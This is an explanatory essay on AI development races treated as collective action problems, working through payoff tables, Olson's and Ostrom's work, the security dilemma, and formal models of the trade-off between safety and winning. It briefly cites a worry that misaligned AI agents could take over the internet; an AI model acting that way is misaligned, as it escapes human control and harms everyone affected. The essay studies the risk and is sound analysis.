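# Races, Collective Action Failure and the Agreements That Can Stop Them

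## What a race is and when it is a collective action failure

A race is a contest in which each party gains by being ahead of its rivals, so speed has value apart from what the parties produce. Companies race for patents, states race to build up arms, and both now race to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Such contests can leave every participant worse off than if all had held back. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, explains why participants race anyway and gives some idea of what an agreement must contain to stop them.

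### Two companies that would both rather go slower

Anthropic and OpenAI build competing AI models, and in September 2026 the heads of both said that the work was moving too fast. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress could outrun people's ability to control it. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026), but competition between them made their proposals depend on others acting too. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators unilaterally, but he left limits on the pace itself to coordination, which he expected to allow time for safety work without any loss of commercial advantage.

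Chief executives have reasons to say such things whether or not they are true. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked in its headline whether the pause was really a strategic retreat. But suppose both men meant it.

Each company is then a player, meaning a party with a choice to make, here between racing (going as fast as possible) and restraint (holding back). A payoff is a number for how much a player likes an outcome, all things counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that races gains 4 from extra revenue. Its haste also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and that added risk lowers each company's payoff by 3. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only Anthropic races, it gets 4 − 3 = 1 and OpenAI gets −3. If both race, each gets 4 − 3 − 3 = −2.

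If OpenAI holds back, Anthropic gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If OpenAI races, Anthropic gets −2 by racing and −3 by holding back. Anthropic therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does OpenAI. Both race and get −2, although each would get 0 if neither raced. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning the only set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies this test to two states that must each race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. Game theorists call a game with payoffs like Anthropic's and OpenAI's a prisoner's dilemma, and other payoffs give other games.

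The trouble arises because each company ignores the loss of 3 that its haste causes the other. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to others that a party ignores when deciding how to act. An agreement between the two companies would make each take the other's loss into account, but it would not address the harm an accident does to everyone else. A pace that suits both companies could therefore still be too fast for the public.

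Timing also matters, because the revenue comes now and any accident would come later. A discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to a payoff one period later. With a factor of 0.9 a year, a loss of 6 counts as 5.4 if it is a year off and as 6 × 0.9³ ≈ 4.4 if it is three years off. In the example, mutual racing brings each company 4 now and a loss of 6 from risk, so both still prefer mutual restraint if the loss is three years off. If it is four years off, the loss counts as only 3.9, which is less than the 4 gained now, and the companies no longer have a shared interest in slowing down. Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. If he is right about the timing, discounting makes little difference.

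### Patents, armaments and the atmosphere

A patent race ends when the first competitor finishes and takes the prize, leaving the others with little or nothing. *To regulate or not* (2019) models AI development as a similar race to build a transformative system, in which developers who follow safety procedures pay an extra cost and move more slowly.

An arms race has no finish line. Each state wants to be ahead, or at least not behind. If two states each build a hundred missiles, the balance between them is unchanged, and both have paid for a hundred missiles. Neither wants to stop, because it would fall behind by however many the other builds next.

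Greenhouse gas emissions are different again, because a country gains from its own factories and cars, not from out-emitting its neighbours, and the harm spreads over everyone. Restraint is hard because of free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without restraining oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the example of a person who does not do his share to keep the atmosphere clean, and treats such free riding as serious enough to explain why societies pass laws against polluting. Free riding also occurs in arms races, where a state that keeps building while its rival disarms gains both a less dangerous rival and a lead.

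AI development mixes all of these. For companies, the prize is fairly concrete. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance ahead of listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. For states, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the plausible target is any AI powerful enough to confer a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead that rivals cannot undo. But nobody knows how powerful that AI would have to be, or whether any AI would confer such an advantage. The winner would also get no exclusive right like a patent, and could lose its lead. Amodei wants stronger protection against the theft of models and their unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which would hardly be necessary if being first guaranteed a lasting lead.

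Of the races in AI, the one between the United States and China most resembles an arms race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares the AI race to the nuclear arms race of the Cold War, in which taking part may have served each side's short-term interest but left humanity worse off. In the role-playing exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players raced as companies, as state-backed companies and directly as states, and in most games states raced through their companies. The comparison with weapons is limited because a missile has little use without an enemy, while AI may help to cure diseases. Holding back on AI therefore means giving up possible benefits like these as well as a lead.

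AI also resembles emissions in that the harm spreads. A loss of control over a powerful system would hurt careful developers along with careless ones. But a single holdout is probably more dangerous in AI. Emissions add up, so one small country's refusal to cut them does limited damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for all. If so, restraint by nine developers out of ten may provide much less than nine tenths of the safety that restraint by all ten would.

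### What a collective action failure is, and what only looks like one

A collective action failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could reach together, and that no party can improve for itself by changing course alone. Many races don't meet this definition, but a race does if each party gets −2 from racing, all could get 0 by acting together, and none would do better by stopping alone.

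Some races are real conflicts of interest. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a state, losing −10, and a truce 0. If both sides put their chances at one half, racing is worth 0 on average to each, and any shared risk of disaster makes both prefer the truce. If one side puts its chances at 80 percent, racing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to it, so it prefers a truce only if the risk lowers that value by more than 6. Otherwise, no agreement would leave both sides better off than racing, unless it paid the stronger side to stop. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Whether Washington and Beijing are stuck in a collective action failure or want incompatible things depends on how likely each thinks it is to win and how much shared danger it sees.

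Other races happen because an actor has the facts wrong. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the case for racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence) assumes that some other actor is racing or is likely to. A state that wrongly believes this is racing against nobody, and good information would be enough to stop it. In a collective action failure, everyone may have the facts right and still race.

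Some races benefit the public. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) describes competing firms that all want a high price. Each finds it profitable to sell more, so the price falls until all of them earn less. This is a collective action failure for the sellers, but not for sellers and buyers taken together, because buyers would lose if the sellers held back. Firms racing to produce a vaccine may likewise duplicate each other's work but still help patients by finishing early, as long as the haste does not make the vaccine dangerous.

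AI companies are open to the same challenge. Their customers gain from better and cheaper models, and an agreement among rivals to slow down looks a lot like a cartel. This is presumably why Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. The case for restraint therefore has to rest on harm to outsiders that outweighs the benefit they get from speed. Competition can also improve safety, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then took more interest in the practice, though this is his account of his own company. He grants that the effect works best for the leader, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

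### Olson's argument

Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they all agree on the aim and how to reach it. Social scientists before him had commonly assumed that they would, much as one person acts on his own interest.

He defines a collective good, for a given group, as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from any member once some member has it. Achieving a common aim provides such a good, since everyone who shares the aim enjoys the result, but the cost falls on whoever does the work. Let V be the gain to the whole group, F the fraction of it that reaches one member, and C the cost. The group gains overall whenever V > C, but a self-interested member acting alone will provide the good only if F × V > C. When V > C but F × V ≤ C, the good is worth having, but no self-interested member will provide it alone.

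Members who do supply something supply too little. If T is the amount provided, a member stops where his share of the extra benefit equals the extra cost, F × dV/dT = dC/dT. The group would be best off if he continued until the whole extra benefit equaled the extra cost, dV/dT = dC/dT.

Group size matters because F shrinks as members join. Let V be 100 and C be 15. In a group of four equal members, each gets 25, so any one of them would gain by paying for the good alone. In a group of ten, each gets 10, so none would gain by paying alone, even though the good is worth more than six times its cost. If one of the ten gets 40 of the 100, that member pays and the other nine free ride, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. David Hume had noticed the effect of numbers two centuries earlier, writing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.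 Taylor points out in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation* that the discounting of future benefits is also an important part of Hume's account.

Large groups need what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward or punish each member according to whether he did his part. The incentive has to be worth more to a member than what he contributes. Taxation is the standard example, and Olson writes that no major state in modern history has supported itself with voluntary dues, however strong its citizens' patriotism.

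Olson argues that a member of a large group has no reason to contribute for fear that others will copy his shirking, because nobody would notice it. This seems right for an industry of a thousand small firms, but not for two governments or a handful of AI companies that watch each other's releases. Olson had a separate category for such cases, the "intermediate" group, in which no member gains enough to provide the good alone but each can see what the others do. Such a group may or may not obtain the good, and it never does so without some coordination. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics also treats small numbers as a condition that can ultimately make collective action possible, but it notes that groups usually take quite some time to get there, and AI developers may not have that time.

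Olson also distinguished lobbying groups from firms in a market. A lobbying group welcomes new members and loses little when someone stays out, because outsiders can enjoy the benefits it wins without taking anything from its members. In a market, a firm that stays out of an agreement to restrict output takes sales from the firms that joined. An agreement to slow down AI partly resembles the market case, because a company or state that stays out gains the lead that members give up.

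### Villages that manage, and what states lack

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". She spent much of her career showing how often people prove it wrong. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases of farmers, herders and fishers who kept a shared resource going for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than he could feed over the winter, and a local official fined offenders and kept half the money. The arrangements that lasted shared several features. Everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource, the users had a say in the rules, and the monitors answered to the users. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences. Users could settle disputes cheaply, and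 the government let them organise themselves. Ostrom also described groups that failed, so her evidence shows that self-government is common but not assured.

Rival states are at a disadvantage on several of these points. Villagers can see each other's cows on the pasture, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that racing in AI is likely to promote secrecy. Villagers also deal with one another constantly. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett says regional environmental problems are easier than global ones partly because fewer countries take part and neighbours meet often enough to repay good and bad treatment.

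The larger difference is that states, unlike a village, have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Barrett notes that even players who meet only once can cooperate if a third party will enforce their agreement. The International Court of Justice can put pressure on a government, but no institution can make it comply. A state is free not to sign a treaty, and if it signs and then breaks the treaty, there may be nobody able to force it to comply. Dividing the resource into property doesn't solve this problem, because property rights also need an enforcer.

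States keep most of their treaty promises. Barrett suggests that custom and the fear of a bad reputation may make governments keep their word, or that governments may promise only what they would have done anyway. If the second explanation is right, even perfect compliance is little evidence that treaties restrain governments.

In principle, companies are better off than states here, because a legislature can bind all the companies within its reach at once. In his second essay, dated November 2026, Amodei asks for a law that sets speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. But the US government, which would have to hold Anthropic and OpenAI to a slower pace, is itself racing China, and the Los Angeles Times describes the White House as unwilling to lose its edge.

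Barrett faults the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases, for concentrating on targets and timetables while giving little thought to participation and enforcement. Any remedy for a race has to address participation and enforcement before it sets targets. It has to settle who joins and what happens to the agreement if one rival stays out. It also needs a way to check that members are holding back, and to reveal a breach soon enough for the others to respond. Finally, it has to settle who compensates the parties that lose more than they gain from restraint, and who punishes a cheat, since punishing usually hurts the punisher too.

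## Which game the racers are playing

The numbers invented above for Anthropic and OpenAI gave a prisoner's dilemma. Equally believable numbers give other games, and a remedy that works in one game can be useless or unnecessary in another. Most writing about races concerns four games, and *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) refers readers to a 1966 taxonomy for the rest. In each table below, parties A and B choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

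### Four payoff tables

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with the two companies, racing is better for each party whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though each party would get 3 if both held back and gets only 1 if both race. Promises don't help, because a party that believes its rival's promise gains 2 by breaking its own. The remedy is an enforced penalty for racing. If the penalty is more than 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. When parties deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of a renewed race may serve as the penalty.

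| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, retells the Rousseau story that gives the stag hunt its name. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will leave his post if he expects someone else to leave. In a race with these payoffs, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

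How much trust does restraint take? Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A party that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, although it likes mutual restraint best of all. (If both parties restrain with a probability of exactly 2/3, neither can gain by changing, but the slightest shift in trust upsets this third equilibrium.)

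Neither party here wants to cheat a rival that holds back, so the remedy is assurance, meaning good evidence that the other will hold back. This should be easier to provide than enforcement. According to the lecture slides *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), Barrett's work on environmental treaties suggests that states coordinate fairly easily but struggle to enforce cooperation.

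| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each party does best to yield if its rival races and to race if its rival yields. In two of the game's equilibria, one party races and the other yields. In the third, each races with probability one half, so they collide one time in four. The trouble is that each side tries to convince the other that it cannot stop. They need a rule on who yields, such as taking turns. Both have reason to obey it, since a party that expects the other to race gets 1 by yielding and 0 by racing.

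| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, racing is best for each party whatever the other does, so an observer of either game would see two rivals racing and refusing to stop. But in deadlock both parties prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and no other outcome would be better for both. This is not a collective action failure, and the racers need no remedy. Two companies that expect AI to cure diseases and think the risks are small may be in this position.

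The same rivals may play different games at different stages. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, compares building nuclear weapons with using them. If building lowers a state's payoff by 1 and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival, the lone builder gets 1, its unarmed rival gets −2, and two builders get −1 each, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. Once both have arsenals that can survive an attack, the game is a stag hunt. A state that strikes first gets −2 because the other hits back, so it prefers peace at 0, but if it expects an attack, it prefers to strike as well and get −4 instead of −5.

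### How mistrust alone can start a race

Jervis adds a difficulty that Rousseau's hunters did not have, which he calls the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours, but Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. Those countries had reason to arm even if they believed that Britain meant only to protect itself. AI can pose the same problem, because a system that finds weaknesses in a government's own computers can also find them in other people's.

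The dilemma is most harmful when states cannot tell what their rivals want. Suppose that A and B both have the stag hunt payoffs, but neither can see the other's. Each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will race regardless. Even if A trusts every stag hunter to restrain itself, it sees only a 60 percent chance that B will do so. A needs a 67 percent chance to restrain itself, so it races. B reasons the same way, and both get 2 instead of 4 even though neither wanted to exploit the other.

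Each then sees the other racing and will probably take this as proof of bad intentions, even though parties in these conditions race whether or not their intentions are bad. Political scientists call the result a spiral. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes it as competition and worsening relations between states that seek only security.

Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) centers on this uncertainty. He defines mistrust as the belief that the other side would rather exploit cooperation than return it. His solution is a costly signal, a concession that a trustworthy state would make and an exploiter would not. With the payoffs above, a concession that harms both equally cannot distinguish them, because the exploiter has more to gain. An exploiter that tricks its rival into restraint moves from 1 to 5, so it would accept a loss of up to 4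 to do so. A stag hunter that escapes mutual racing moves from 2 to 4 and would accept a loss of only 2. Admitting inspectors might distinguish them, because inspection harms a party with a secret project far more than a party without one.

A may also race because it thinks that B distrusts it, even if A is nearly certain that B is a stag hunter. Jervis points out that a hunter who voices suspicion makes the others more likely to fear that he will leave, and so more likely to leave themselves. Similarly, a government that justifies its own programme by warning about its rival's may make the rival more likely to race, even if the warning is sincere.

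A party also cannot rely on asking its rival which game it thinks it is in, because the rival may gain by misleading it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party that plans to race while the other stops gains by seeming ready to stop, and in chicken, a party can press the other to yield by seeming unable to stop. When Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", officials in Beijing could have heard a man who prefers racing to any truce, one who wanted them to yield, or a politician addressing voters. If Beijing assumes that he prefers racing to any truce and races, Washington's best reply is to race too, even if it would have kept an agreement.

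How much trust restraint requires depends heavily on what happens to a party that restrains itself alone. If that payoff in the stag hunt falls from 0 to −10, the condition becomes 4p − 10(1 − p) ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 12/13, or about 92 percent. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. He recalls that opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America's margin of safety was wide enough to allow a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. People disagree in much the same way about whether a country could live with coming second in AI.

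### Whether a shared catastrophe makes racing irrational

Some people hope that the danger itself will stop the race, since nobody has reason to hurry towards a disaster that would kill the winner too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* formalizes this argument. Let winning be worth W, catastrophe −D, and mutual restraint 0. If a newly built superintelligence causes catastrophe with probability q, building it alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative when q > W/(W + D), and the game is then a stag hunt. The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if W and D are equal.

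*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. But W may be larger for the people who decide than for their countries. One reader of the essay objected that superintelligence could save a leader from ageing and death, and a leader who believes this may accept a lot of risk.

All of this assumes that a party's rival holds back. Those who favour racing usually reply that the rival won't. On their view, the danger is then the same whether or not the party races, so its choice affects only who gets the prize.

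Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, turns this reply into a model. Two states are racing to deploy an AGI worth V. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and π rises with the time spent on safety research. With probability 1 − π it ruins both states, at a cost of D to each. In the strictest version the follower gets nothing from a safe AGI, so the payoffs are:

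- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same in both lines. Leading is better than following whenever πV > I, however large D may be.

With the invented values I = 8, π = 0.8 and D = 100, leading beats following once V exceeds 10. But deploying has a positive expected value only when 0.8V exceeds 20 + 8, so V must be above 35. The range from 10 to 35 is what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects a loss. At V = 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20. Doubling D to 200 raises the upper limit to 60 but leaves the lower one at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment.

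The algebra is sound, but it depends on some strong assumptions, including that the follower gets almost nothing. If the follower gets 40 percent of a safe AGI's value, the region shrinks to between 50 and about 58, and at an equal split it disappears. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize, and also making the leader deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate.

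Another assumption, which Tan relaxes, is that both states are equally likely to fail. A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's gains an extra reason to go first, equal to D times the difference in their chances of success. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, it expects a payoff of −30 from following and −28 from deploying first, even if its AGI has no economic value. So the more such a state fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. A state that thought its rival was more careful would instead have a reason to wait.

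Comparing the leader with the follower assumes that somebody will deploy, and this assumption matters most. It leaves out the case in which neither deploys and both get 0. At V = 20, a state that expects its rival to wait should wait as well, since 0 is better than −12. If both rush, and each has an even chance of leading, each expects −16. The payoffs are therefore −12 for a lone racer, 0 for mutual restraint, −16 for mutual racing and −20 for a lone restrainer, which makes the game a stag hunt. When V is between 35 and 60, a lone racer does better than it would under mutual restraint, but both states still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 60, each state expects to gain even if both race, and the game is deadlock. Tan writes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. This seems too pessimistic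 inside the suicide region, where each side already does better by keeping an agreement it expects the other to keep. Tan does acknowledge that a state would go back to weighing the danger if it could verify that its rival was unable to deploy.

Long before AI, people also overlooked the possibility that neither side would race. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one, and if both built, they would merely have wasted money. It concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that the memorandum never mentions the possibility of neither side building.

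*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race that can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and both suffer a loss c if either accelerates. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 10 and reaching it second is worth 2, and that each country has a 50 percent chance of coming first if both choose the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points whatever its rival does, which is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If the rival accelerates, the country suffers c either way, so it gains 2 by accelerating too. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating brings on the loss c, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 2. The game is therefore a prisoner's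 dilemma if c is 1 and a stag hunt if c is 4.

These payoffs also show how much trust restraint requires. If the rival will restrain with probability p, accelerating always brings a gain of 2 but causes the shared cost c only if the rival would have restrained. Restraint is therefore better when p × c > 2. With c = 4, a country must believe its rival is more than 50 percent likely to restrain, and with c = 20, more than 10 percent. The shared cost is irrelevant to a country's choice only if the country is certain its rival will race.

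People in the field use the term "warning shots" for disasters bad enough to frighten everyone but not to end the race by themselves. Tan predicts that they will do little unless they change the payoffs, since D drops out. Where some trust exists, however, a higher estimate of the shared cost lowers the amount of trust that restraint needs. This may not always help, because a frightened state may also conclude that its rival is the careless one. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks the same way. If only one of them takes the warning seriously, the other still races, and the first may have no better choice than to follow.

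Both models also assume that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 30 percent, joining the race adds a tenth of D to the expected loss. With a gain of 2 from joining, holding back is then better even against a racing rival once D exceeds 20. If one racer is fairly safe but two together are very dangerous, the game is chicken. The essay's author concedes a similar point in the comments: if a loser's AI could also cause catastrophe, restraint might be best whatever the other side did. But if the least cautious developer determines the risk for everyone, a second racer adds little danger, and most of the danger does cancel out. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and thinks they could create conditions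 for cooperation. Which of these descriptions fits AI is an unsettled technical question.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups would pay to avoid a shared loss. Thirty groups of six students took part, and each student received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90 percent risk reached the target, one of the ten facing 50 percent did, and none of the ten facing 10 percent did.

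The groups were not all playing the same game, so these results do not simply show a steady decline in cooperation. A fair share was €20, which left a player with €20 if the group succeeded. A player who kept everything in a group that missed the target ended up with an average of €4 at 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. The groups facing the smallest risk were close to deadlock and were better off not paying. Failure was clearly a collective action failure only at 90 percent risk, where half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. Players could see each other's payments but could not discuss them.

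Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate and tested whether knowing the threshold for avoiding a loss mattered. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into forty groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the pool fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying chips, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, none of it binding.

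Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. For other groups, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after the purchases, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. The experimenters also varied whether players knew the size of the loss, which was between €10 and €20 in the uncertain version.

| What the players did not know | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
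|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation because it reduced what a player gained by buying one more chip. When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and each of the ten players has promised 15 chips, a player who holds back even one causes every player, himself included, to lose €15. This is a stag hunt, which most groups can solve by talking. (In both groups that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than pledged.) When the threshold may lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 on a chip that costs €1, although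 the ten players together gain €2. This brings back the prisoner's dilemma, and most players bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

AI developers know less than these students, who at least knew the range. Nobody can say at what level of capability people would lose control of AI, or whether there is a sharp threshold at all. By the experiment's arithmetic, narrowing the range from 100 chips to about 15 would have made the last expensive chip worth buying for a single player acting alone. Research that locates the danger more precisely could therefore do more to encourage restraint than its technical findings suggest.

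The size of the stakes matters too. If the range had stayed at 100 chips but the loss had been €95 or more instead of €15, each chip would again have been worth buying, as long as the other players bought theirs. A catastrophe that kills everyone might be large enough to have this effect, but only on decision-makers who believe the danger is real and think their own restraint changes the odds. A laboratory experiment with €15 at stake can't show how many decision-makers meet both conditions.

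Negotiators who cannot find the real threshold can agree on an artificial one. Governments did this when they accepted a 2°C limit on warming in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, but then, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, they pledged emissions cuts that were almost certain to miss it. Developers would be similarly tempted to exceed a limit on the computing power used to train AI. A developer that went slightly over would have little reason to think it had set off a disaster, so the agreement would need its own penalty for exceeding the limit.

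## How competition for a prize lowers safety

In the four games, each party had only two choices, racing or restraint. Real developers choose from a range of options, such as how many months to spend testing a model or how much computing power to give to safety work. Economists studied choices of this kind long before AI, in models of firms racing for a patent.

### What patent races showed

In 1979 Glenn Loury showed that firms racing for a patent spend more on research than is good for society, if the invention is worth no more to the public than to its owner. Suppose a patent is worth 100, and either of two equal firms can spend 20 to raise its chance of winning the patent by 25 percentage points, whatever the other does. The better chance is worth 25 to each firm, so both spend, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Their chances stay equal, and together they spend 40 to get the invention somewhat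 sooner.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1985 that a firm gives up once it is far enough behind. If spending the same 20 would raise a trailing firm's chance only from 5 to 15 percent, the firm is better off keeping the money, and the leader can then slow down. In their 1987 model, which adds luck, firms try hardest when they are level.

If AI worked the same way, a developer with a long lead would have room to be careful, and a distant rival would have no reason to be reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states with risky new technologies, gives this some support. In the model, a lagging state does not use the technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that state is not very capable. But unlike a patent racer, an AI developer that is behind can catch up by skipping safety work, and it gives up little by doing so if it was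 going to lose anyway.

### Trading caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of the trade-off between safety and winning. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability x at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

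A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

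Suppose first that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, three things matter:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is the chance that its score would otherwise have fallen just short of the best rival's.
- Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of se.
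- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε.

A team that cuts its safety by ε gains ε × se/µ and loses ε/n. No team wants to change its safety when the two are equal, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Safety falls as rivals are added because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

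If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', the same comparison gives a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 for two teams with e = 1. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 2µ/3. At µ = 1, its safety therefore averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster is 0.67.

If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. With e = 1 and a margin of 0.3, it can choose s = 0.3 and still match the score of a rival that takes no precautions. If it chose a higher s, the rival could win with a small chance of avoiding disaster, which the rival would prefer to losing. Two teams are µ/3 apart on average, so at µ = 1 the chance of disaster is again 0.67.

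The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams.

| µ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

### Why knowing more can be worse

In this model, a team's safety matters only if the team wins. A team that knows it is weak seldom wins, so it risks little by being reckless and may beat a slightly better rival. Strong teams do not make up for this by being safer. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the strongest possible team chooses s = 0.5, the same level every team chooses when teams don't know their own capability, and every weaker team chooses less.

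When both teams' capabilities are public knowledge, the danger comes from close races, since even two excellent teams will drop their precautions if they are evenly matched. Close races remain fairly common even when skill counts for a lot. At µ = 10, the chance that the teams are close enough to cut corners when capabilities are public is 19 percent, compared with a 4 percent chance that both are weak enough to cut corners when each knows only its own capability.

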